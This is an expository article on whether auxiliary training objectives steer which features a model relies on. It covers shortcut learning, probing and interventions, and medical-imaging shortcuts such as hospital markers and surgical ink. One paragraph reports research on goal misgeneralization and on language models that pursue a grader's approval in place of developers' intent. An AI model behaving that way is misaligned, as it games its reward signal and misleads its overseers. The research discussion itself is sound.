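# Can auxiliary objectives control which features a model relies on?

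## Encoding a feature and relying on it

Training adjusts a machine-learning model step by step to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model does its job. An auxiliary objective is an extra term that designers add to this loss. The main term covers the model's main task, such as recognising pneumonia on a chest X-ray, while the auxiliary term covers something else, such as outlining the lungs on the same image. Designers often add an auxiliary term to get better results from limited data, but some want it to make the model base its answers on features of the input that they would accept as evidence. An extra term may not achieve this, because a model can carry information about a feature and still give answers that do not depend on it.

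### The network and its loss

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of the network is an encoder, which turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of numbers called the shared representation. A head, often just the last layer, turns that list into one output. Several heads can use the same encoder, so a network can identify both the animal and the landscape in a photograph from the same list.

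Training starts from a set of examples with known answers. For each batch, the training program computes the loss and its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Nothing in this procedure specifies which features the network should use to lower the loss.

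Most auxiliary objectives fit a general form that Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, wrote out as follows:

L = L_main(θ, φ_main) + λ L_aux(θ, φ_aux)

Here θ denotes the parameters of the shared encoder, and φ_main and φ_aux denote those of the two heads. The weight λ sets how strongly the auxiliary task affects the encoder, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training on the main task alone. Each training step moves the encoder against the combined gradient ∇L_main + λ∇L_aux. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a single parameter, L_main = (θ − 10)² and L_aux = θ². At θ = −20 both terms push θ upwards, so the auxiliary term helps the main task, but at θ = 5 they push in opposite directions. The weighted sum of the losses has its minimum at θ = 10/(1 + λ), so training with λ = 1 ends at 5, halfway between the two tasks' optima.

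The main head's parameters, φ_main, appear only in L_main, so only the main loss trains them. An auxiliary term of this kind can change what information the encoder makes available, but the main head may not use the new information.

A better score on the main task does not settle whether the head uses it. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, analysed networks with two outputs on one hidden layer, in a setting where the auxiliary task leaves the best solution to the main task exactly where it was. For linear networks and small training steps, they derived the main-task error as a fraction of the error without the auxiliary task:

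1 − ρ² λ(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two heads' weights. The best λ is √2 − 1, about 0.41, whatever the value of ρ. Even for identical tasks (ρ = 1) it cuts the error by only about 17%, and at λ = 1 the benefit is gone. The gain comes from a trade-off between noise in the training labels and the effective size of the training steps. The function that the network converges towards stays the same, so here an auxiliary task improves the score with no change in which features the ideal solution uses.

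### Shortcuts and shifts

A feature is a property of the input that a model can compute and use, such as the outline of an animal or the colour of the ground. Suppose a network learns to recognise cows from photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how such networks can do very well on typical photographs but fail on a cow on a beach. Grass is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. The move from pastures to beaches is a distribution shift, a change between training and use in how often features and labels occur together. In medical imaging, hospital markers on X-rays have been shortcuts of this kind.

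Developers usually hold back a random part of their data as the test set. A shortcut that works on the training data works there too, so ordinary testing cannot expose it. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network could have separated the training images by at least three features, which were the object's shape, its number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and its location (stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left). It did very well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance on images that broke the link with location.

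Definitions of a shortcut differ on whether the spurious part of the input must carry information about the answer that the core part lacks. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires this to be true in training. In the cow example, it would be true if some photographs were so blurred that the grass gave a better clue than the animal. The most accurate model for such data has to use the grass, so steering it away will lower accuracy on familiar images. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, study the more hopeful case, in which the animal alone would be enough for the best possible score but the network uses the grass anyway. A model that uses the animal and a model that uses the grass can then score equally well, and the training data don't determine which one the network learns. D'Amour, Heller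 and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. It gives an auxiliary objective its best chance, because the extra term only has to favor one of two equally accurate models.

When two features both predict the label, training on the main loss usually favors one of them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network trained on data where the correct answer depends on a combination of two inputs, but a simpler, linear feature also correlates with the label. It proves that when this correlation is as strong as possible, the simpler feature inevitably comes to dominate during gradient training. An auxiliary term may have to counteract a similar bias from the main loss.

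Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue their designers' intended aims, worry about the same ambiguity in goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a language model that pursues its grader's approval behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intent while the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The two models can behave differently once the grader no longer rewards it.

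### Encoding without reliance

A network encodes a feature if an observer can determine the feature from the network's internal state. It relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its output. It relies on the feature more if the output changes by a larger amount or on more inputs.

A network can encode one feature well and still rely on another. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) show this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using images that combine waterbirds or landbirds with a background of water or land. They trained one network on images in which bird and background always matched. On the hardest combination of bird and background, it classified 38.4% of test images correctly, but it reached 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The first network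 had therefore encoded the birds almost as well as the second, but it relied heavily on the background when there was one, largely because its last layer gave the background features too much weight.

These networks started with an advantage because they had already been trained on a large general image collection. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy picture in the top half and a harder one in the bottom half. They could often still recover the harder feature from the representation, even when the network scored 0% on images where the halves disagreed. The exception was the pairing with the largest difference in difficulty, handwritten digits above photographs of cars and trucks, when the digit correlated perfectly with the label. Training can also weaken the encoding of features the task does not need. *What shapes feature representations?*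 (2020) found that training made the feature that determined the label easier to read than in an untrained network, and made features unrelated to the label harder to read. So a network may ignore the intended feature because its encoder lost that feature or because its head gives it little weight, and a second prediction task directly addresses only the first of these causes.

To find out whether a network encodes a feature, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the feature from the network's internal state. They often score it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the network uses it, because the probe is added after training and plays no part in producing the network's output. *Causal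 Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example, a network that adds three numbers i, j and k. One of its internal values equals i + j and another equals i + j + k. The network multiplies the first by zero and outputs the second, so a probe can recover i + j perfectly from the first value even though that value has no effect on the output.

An intervention is a change to an input feature or an internal value, made to see what happens to the output. Pasting the cow onto sand is an intervention on the input. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) intervened on the internal state of BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions in the representation that the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common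 value. Probes had found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Deleting coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut it from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. An intervention therefore measures whether a model uses a feature, but only at the place where the researcher makes the change. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

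Later work found the same gap in newer models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, predicted patients' sex from the models' representations with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing this information lowered the AUROC for detecting ten kinds of chest finding by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it lowered detection AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 patient characteristics. They removed only what a linear model could predict and refitted the classifier after each removal, so their figures show how much a newly fitted linear classifier loses, but not what an existing classification head relied on.

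Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, came closer to that question. They split a language model's internal state into thousands of components and ranked them in two ways, by how much weight a truth probe gave them and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top 100 components in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing components from this overlap flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

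### Four ways to steer

Designers have tried to move reliance with four kinds of auxiliary objective. The table applies each to the cow classifier.

| Way to steer | What the extra term does | With cows and grass |
|---|---|---|
| Reward encoding the intended feature | Penalises the errors of a second head that predicts the feature | A second head must trace the animal's outline |
| Force the answer through the feature | Penalises errors in human-named concepts, from which the network must compute its answer | The network first predicts "horns", "udder" and "hooves", then decides from these |
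| Reward looking in the right place | Penalises the influence of regions that people have marked as irrelevant | Pixels outside the animal should not sway the answer |
| Penalise the shortcut | Penalises traces of a known shortcut in the shared representation | The representation should not reveal whether the ground is grass or sand |

Auxiliary objectives act on different parts of the network. Rewarding the model for encoding a feature shapes the encoder but leaves the main head free to ignore that feature. Requiring the model to compute its answer from named concepts restricts the information it can use, but only if the concept representations carry no other information. Penalizing the influence of input regions that should not matter does constrain the main head, but it requires a reliable measure of influence, and the model can still rely on the wrong feature within the right region.

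Someone must identify a shortcut before a training objective can penalise it. Makar and colleagues, for instance, label the background of each training image. They weight the examples so that background and answer are no longer correlated, then penalise any difference between the representations of images with one background and those with the other. Some alignment proposals apply these ideas to the internal states of language models.

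Changing the training data is the obvious alternative to all four. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin moved. Auxiliary objectives are therefore most useful when designers cannot get enough of these counterexamples.

### What "reliably" requires

An auxiliary objective controls reliance only if it does so consistently across training runs. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that sets its random elements, such as the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the seed. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten eye disease classifiers that differed only in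 the random starting values for their final stage of training also varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted one speech recognition model six times from identical starting parameters. The six versions differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate on familiar recordings but by 8.57 points on another collection, where the version that had been best on the familiar ones was the worst. Seeds can also determine which rule a network learns. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines networks that classify strings of parentheses. Some learned to check for proper nesting, while others only compared the number of opening and closing parentheses. The difference shows only on strings unlike those in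 training.

One run with an auxiliary objective that beats one run without it is therefore weak evidence. The difference has to exceed the variation between seeds, which researchers have to estimate for their own setting. Ginjala and colleagues estimated it for a measure of unequal treatment, the gap in error rate between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups divided by the overall error rate. Two single runs had to differ by more than 0.30 on this measure for the difference to exceed seed variation.

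The effect should also hold on more than one dataset and under more than one shift, since a classifier that no longer relies on grass may still rely on the sky. Makar and colleagues require, more strictly, that the model's expected loss stay the same however the association between background and label changes. A model that does not rely on the background will meet this condition, but meeting it is not enough to show that the reliance is gone.

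Finally, there has to be a way to check whether a model relies on a feature. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test: comparing performance across subgroups, measuring performance on data from a shifted distribution, and changing one thing about an individual input and comparing the outputs. The third is closest to the definition of reliance, but it is also the hardest to arrange. Moving a cow from grass to sand takes only image-editing software, but producing two chest X-rays that differ only in whether the patient has pneumonia is itself a research problem.

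## Shortcuts that medical imaging models took

Medical images contain traces of the care a patient has already received. Staff use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too ill to move, surgeons mark skin before cutting it, and a treated patient may have a chest tube. These traces often accompany disease, so a network can score well by detecting them. Most of the best-documented cases date from 2018 to 2020 and involve older networks, but they are still useful because researchers traced the shortcuts to their sources and, in several cases, tested whether the network relied on them.

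### Hospitals with different rates of disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labeled the hospital's images from written reports also counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

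A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals combined. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone reached 0.861 on the same test. When each hospital was tested separately, so that knowing the hospital did not help, the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined test did not reveal this weakness because its images had the same imbalance between hospitals as the training images.

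The network scored 0.815 on the Indiana data. This drop is weak evidence of a shortcut because the data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on data from only one hospital scored lower in Indiana, at 0.756 for Mount Sinai and 0.725 for NIH. Pooling the data made the headline score misleading, but it did not appear to harm performance at a new hospital.

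Zech and colleagues provided better evidence with an experiment that controlled how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
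|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at its training hospitals. As the rates diverged, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The Indiana intervals are wide and overlap, so the growing gap between the last two columns is more informative than any single Indiana figure.

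A separate network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But the network could also identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image, on average, so covering the token would not have been enough. Using only one hospital's data would not have solved the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient images from emergency department images without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers realised only after looking through the images that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

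Zech and colleagues also trained the pneumonia network to predict eight other findings, such as an enlarged heart, because they expected these auxiliary tasks to improve performance. The network still relied on which hospital an image came from. An enlarged heart was labelled in 33.7% of Mount Sinai's images and 2.5% of NIH's, so recognising the hospital lowered the auxiliary loss too.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups built datasets with the most extreme form of the hospital problem. They took images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this design with 408 positive images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific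 papers, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They also assembled a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, where the positive and negative images came from more similar sources. They trained networks on each dataset, which reached AUROCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other, about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the drop occurred because images chosen for publication may show unusually clear disease, which would make the first dataset easier. They relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop persisted. It also persisted in simpler networks, and in networks trained without the 14 other chest findings that the main network learned alongside COVID-19, so those auxiliary tasks neither caused nor prevented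 the shortcut.

To find the shortcuts, the researchers drew attribution maps, which estimate which regions of an image influenced a prediction. The maps often highlighted left-right markers, image edges and shoulders. The researchers then edited images to test whether the network relied on these features. In one example, they swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the estimate much less. For the positive image, the estimate stayed above 98%, so the network must also have been using something else. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the estimate from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. These edits demonstrate reliance directly, but only for the edited images.

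DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and patients' positions differed between positive and negative images. Some of the remaining performance on the second dataset may therefore have come from shortcuts that worked there too.

### Drains and ink

A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. The NIH's public ChestX-ray14 collection includes many X-rays taken after treatment but still labeled "pneumothorax". *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that was trained on this collection and detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist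 reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain.

The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall score therefore mostly measured performance on patients doctors had already treated, although the untreated cases are the ones that can be fatal. Testing on a random held-out sample could not reveal this, because the sample had the same high share of treated patients.

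This gap between groups does not prove that the network relied on drains. Cases without a drain may be harder to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspected that they were also labelled less accurately. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. Its pneumothorax classifier gave higher confidence scores when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Difficult cases cannot easily explain higher scores in patients without the disease, but this result still comes from comparing different patients, not from adding or removing the drain in an image.

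*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) used an intervention to test a skin cancer network that was approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 magnified images of skin growths. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet surgical ink on the surrounding skin, and also cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

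| Images | Melanomas detected | Moles correctly cleared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The percentages correspond to 17 false alarms without ink, 58 with ink and 3 after cropping. Because the moles were the same each time, the extra false alarms show that the network relied on the ink. The AUROC changed little because ink on every image raised the scores of both melanomas and moles, leaving their ranking largely intact. The ranking could change much more in a clinic where doctors mark only some of their patients.

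The researchers suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, which would make sense if doctors mark the growths they intend to remove. A held-out sample of those images would have the same association, so relying on ink would improve the network's test score. The network also did better on cropped images than on unmarked ones, so the surrounding skin may have been misleading it even without ink, although cropping also enlarges the growth.

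### Comparing similar patients

Editing an image can remove ink, but not the effects of a scanner, which alter every pixel. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) instead changed which patients were compared. The dataset had 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture, along with five facts about each patient and 14 about how the hospital had handled the case. Deep learning could predict all 19 from the image to some degree. It predicted the scanner model perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with only 0.78 for fracture.

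Many of these variables were associated with fracture, since the hospital handles a patient with a suspected fracture differently from one who comes for a routine check. Data on how the hospital handled each patient predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89 without any image, and adding the image did not improve the prediction. An ordinary test set preserves these associations. Badgeley and colleagues removed them by pairing each of the 207 fracture images in the test set with a fracture-free image from a similar patient.

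| How they chose the fracture-free images | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all five patient facts | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient facts and hospital handling | 0.52 |

The model did no better than guessing on the last test. Matching only on age and sex, a common precaution, would have revealed almost nothing.

But this model is an extreme case. Its encoder had been trained only on everyday photographs, and Badgeley and colleagues compressed its output to ten numbers per image before fitting a classifier. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. The numbers may have contained very little information about fractures, in which case the classifier had no better feature to use.

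When the researchers applied the same test to a hip fracture network that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparisons. Gale's team had twice as many training images, a higher fracture rate, more careful labels and sharper pictures, and they first used a separate network to crop each image to the hip joint. Any of these could explain the difference, as could having fewer recorded variables to match on. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the network still missed more of the subtle fractures, detecting 90.0% of them compared with 98.1% of fractures overall.

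Using patient and hospital information can be reasonable, since older people do break their hips more often. It becomes a problem when a doctor combines the network's score with the same information. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who treats the score and the patient's details as independent evidence. This gave an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a single model trained on both, because the simulated doctor counted some of the evidence twice.

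### Knees, beans and race

Training a network to predict something the image should not contain can also expose shortcuts. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the networks were surprisingly accurate, which the researchers attribute to clues such as the X-ray equipment and the clinical site. Such accuracy can persist on any held-out test that draws on the same sites. The shortcut was noticeable here because the result made no medical sense, but there would be no such warning if the target were plausible, such as future knee pain.

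In an earlier study of the same X-ray collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) predicted the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy and found that patients and their outcomes differed between centres. The centre is therefore a possible shortcut, but this does not show that a network predicting outcomes relies on it. The diet experiment is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the network must have used something other than knee disease. It does not identify that feature, and some of the signal could come from real differences in age or body weight between people with different diets. According to Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, a network prevented from learning one such clue would learn another that it had previously ignored. The researchers had little success in removing the clues.

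The best-known result on race is from Gichoya and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that networks can predict a patient's race from a medical X-ray. This raises the possibility that a diagnostic network treats patients of different races differently, but it shows only that networks can encode race, not that changing the racial cues would change any diagnosis. Kim and colleagues found a gap between what a network encodes and what it uses for patients' sex.

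More recent encoders still carry demographic information. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 detection methods to representations from seven encoders on one chest X-ray collection and four on another. Three of the methods flagged a shortcut even in artificial data that had none. Of the other ten, three to five flagged sex on the first collection and two or three on the second, with similar or slightly lower counts for age and race. Within every encoder, the pattern of flags was identical for age and race, which Cajas and colleagues treat as a sign that yes-or-no results are too crude to tell the two apart. They also cite evidence that models with stronger demographic encoding tend to have larger performance gaps between groups. Encoding is therefore a reason to investigate a model, although the encoding and the gaps could both result from the same unbalanced training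 data.

### What has improved

Researchers now have better tools for inspecting data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that test whether one property, such as an image's sharpness, separates positive from negative cases. These classifiers detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A collection that passes these tests may still contain shortcuts that no one thought to test for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents a free tool that screens large collections and flags images for people to check. The paper also cautions that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning.

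Audits of trained models usually compare performance across recorded attributes such as sex or hospital. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures caused by unrecorded differences in image acquisition. Grouping images by the network's internal state can help. In the pneumothorax study, it produced one group with many errors, in which 17% of images had drains, and another with few errors, in which 84% did. But the same method failed to separate the relevant groups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, and a person still has to recognise what the images in a group have in common.

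Averages can also be misleading for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that general and medically adapted models can fail on particular findings despite a good overall score. It tested every demographic group on the same mix of findings and labels, so that differences in illness would not be mistaken for differences in how the models treat each group. The failures could come from shortcuts, but also from too few examples or from findings that are hard to see. In pathology, where models read microscope slides of tissue, Cajas and colleagues list the slide's origin among the known shortcuts, which is another case of the hospital problem.

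### Which objectives could have helped

Designers could have used an auxiliary objective against one of these shortcuts only if they knew about the shortcut before training, had labels for it, and had data from enough patients with only the shortcut feature or only the disease.

| Shortcut | Known beforehand? | Labelled? | Separable from the disease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, for pneumonia | As a risk, though not its visible traces | Yes | Yes, both hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia |
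| Image source, for COVID-19 | Knowable, but often overlooked | Yes | No, source and label always matched |
| Drain, for pneumothorax | Familiar to radiologists | Only in the test set, after the audit | Yes, about one case in five had no drain |
| Ink, for melanoma | Apparently not | Apparently not | Yes, by adding ink or cropping it out |
| Scanner and patient details, for hip fracture | Suspected | Yes, 19 variables | Partly, with few fractures to compare |
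| Site and equipment, for knees | In part | In part | In part, but other clues took their place |
| Race, in chest X-rays | Yes | Often | Often, but reliance is not established |
| Failures of vision-language models | No shortcut identified | No | Unknown |

Penalising a known shortcut generally requires a yes to all three questions, and the pneumonia data come closest to meeting that requirement. The hospital label is more useful than a label for any single visible clue, because a penalty on traces of the hospital applies to every image region that reveals it, while a penalty on the metal token would have left dozens of other such regions. The hospital penalty would not necessarily remove differences between departments within one hospital.

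Training a network to ignore where an image came from could not work for the COVID-19 data, as DeGrave and colleagues point out, because source and disease label were identical in training. A representation that revealed nothing about the source would reveal nothing about the label either. Designers could still have penalised the network for responding to swapped markers, but it could then have used the shoulders or the image edges. As a remedy, DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that each hospital supply both positive and negative cases.

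Objectives that favour the intended feature need no labels for the shortcut, but they do need other labels. DeGrave and colleagues suggest training on a score for how much visible evidence of COVID-19 an image contains, which would give the network a more specific target. The scores would have to vary within each source, or the network could still predict them largely from the image's source. Supervising which parts of the image the network uses would work for the ink, which lies outside the mole, but cropping achieved the same thing without an extra loss term. Such supervision would work less well for drains, because on a frontal X-ray a drain often overlaps the lung the network needs to use.

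In the hip data the shortcuts had labels, but there were only 572 fracture images for training and 19 variables to balance. Few patients with a fracture will match a patient without one on all 19 variables, so reweighting would make the result depend heavily on a handful of patients. For the knee X-rays, removing the site or the year from the representation requires only a label for each, but Hill's account suggests that the network would then rely on other clues that nobody had labeled.

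## What adding a second prediction task does

Zech and colleagues trained their pneumonia network to predict eight other findings as well, and it still relied on which hospital an image came from. Researchers call training one network on several prediction tasks multitask learning. It needs only extra labels and an extra output head, so it is the easiest auxiliary objective to try. It can improve a network considerably, but whether it changes the features the network uses for its main task depends on conditions that designers often do not check.

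### Two heads, one encoder

In each training step, both heads compute their outputs from the shared representation, h, and the training program compares these outputs with the labels to get two errors, e_main and e_aux. In the simplest case a head multiplies the numbers in h by a list of weights and adds up the results. Call the main head's weights v and the auxiliary head's weights u. With a squared-error loss, the step pushes the shared representation in the direction

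e_main v + λ e_aux u

and changes the encoder's parameters to match. The main head's weights move in the direction e_main h, which has no term from the auxiliary task.

Suppose h contains two numbers, with v = (0.1, 2), u = (1, 0), e_main = 0.5, e_aux = 1 and λ = 1. The push on h is then (1.05, 1). The auxiliary task supplies almost all of the push on the first number, so the encoder will learn to compute that number better. But the main head gives it a weight of only 0.1, and that weight grows only while the number correlates with the main head's remaining errors. If another feature has removed most of those errors, little is left to make the weight grow. The auxiliary push also disappears once e_aux reaches zero.

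### Why a second task can help

The classic account is Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997). One of its experiments trained small networks to choose a steering direction from a simulated strip of road 32 pixels wide. Some networks learned only to steer, while others, trained on the same images, also predicted eight properties of the road, such as the position of its edges and whether it had one lane or two. The multitask networks' steering error was 16% lower than that of the best single-task networks and 28% lower than the single-task average. On images from a robot's camera, extra tasks cut the error in locating doorknobs by 24% and in recognising door types by 31%.

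Caruana used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to find those at low risk of dying. The 35 laboratory results in the records could not be inputs, because doctors usually have them only after admitting the patient, so Caruana trained the model to predict them as extra outputs. This lowered the death rate by 6% to 12% among the patients ranked as low-risk, depending on how many patients the model had to select, although only three of the five differences were statistically significant.

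An extra output could help for reasons unrelated to the information in its labels, such as by adding noise to training. To rule this out, Caruana shuffled the extra labels among the training cases, which kept their overall distribution but broke their link with the inputs. The multitask networks then did about as well as single-task ones, so the benefit came from the information in the extra labels.

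Caruana describes four ways a second task can help. If both tasks need the same feature and their labels contain independent noise, the network can average out some of the noise. The better estimate also helps the network tell which inputs matter for that feature. A task can "eavesdrop" on a feature that is hard to learn from its own labels but easy to learn from the other task's. Finally, when several internal representations would serve the main task equally well, training tends to produce one that also suits the second task.

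Milanesio and colleagues calculate exactly how a second task averages out noise. For two identical tasks with independent label noise, giving the second task a weight of λ is equivalent to multiplying the step size by 1 + λ and the noise variance by (1 + λ²)/(1 + λ)². At their best weight, λ ≈ 0.41, the noise variance falls by 41%, but the steps become 41% larger, which makes the network fluctuate more around the best solution. The product of the two factors is 0.83, which gives the 17% reduction in error. A second auxiliary task reduces the error further, and an auxiliary task with cleaner labels deserves more weight. If the weights of the two heads are uncorrelated, a linear network gains nothing from the auxiliary task at any λ.

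Averaging out noise leaves the ideal solution unchanged, but the preference for shared representations could change which features a model relies on. Caruana tested the limits of this preference with a main task that had two good solutions, A and B, and a second task that had A and C. When training on the main task alone reached A and B equally often, training on both tasks usually reached A, the shared solution. Caruana then changed the main task so that training on it alone always reached B, and adding the second task did not change that result. The second task usually ended at C, although A would have worked just as well, because the main task was moving the shared layer away from A. A shortcut that lowers the main loss quickly creates a similarly strong preference for one solution.

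### When the two gradients conflict

A second task can also do harm. Negative transfer occurs when sharing a representation makes a network worse at one or more of its tasks. *CRLoMTL* (2026) lists unequal task weights, differences in difficulty or in the amount of data, and conflicting gradients among its causes. The usual measure of conflict is the cosine similarity between the two gradients on the shared parameters:

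cos = (g_main · g_aux) / (|g_main| |g_aux|)

The cosine similarity between the two tasks' gradients equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. As *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) points out, when the value is near 1 the network learns from the auxiliary labels only what it already learns from the main labels, so the most useful values lie between 0 and 1.

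Du and colleagues used the measure to decide when to train on the auxiliary task. Their method adds the auxiliary gradient when the cosine is at least zero and drops it otherwise. In one test, the main and auxiliary tasks were to recognise different kinds of object in photographs. The cosine was higher for similar pairs, such as two kinds of sled dog, and mostly negative for dissimilar ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. On a dissimilar pair, ordinary multitask training did worse than single-task training. Their method eventually recovered the single-task accuracy, but it took effect only after about 15,000 steps, partly because estimates of the cosine are noisy.

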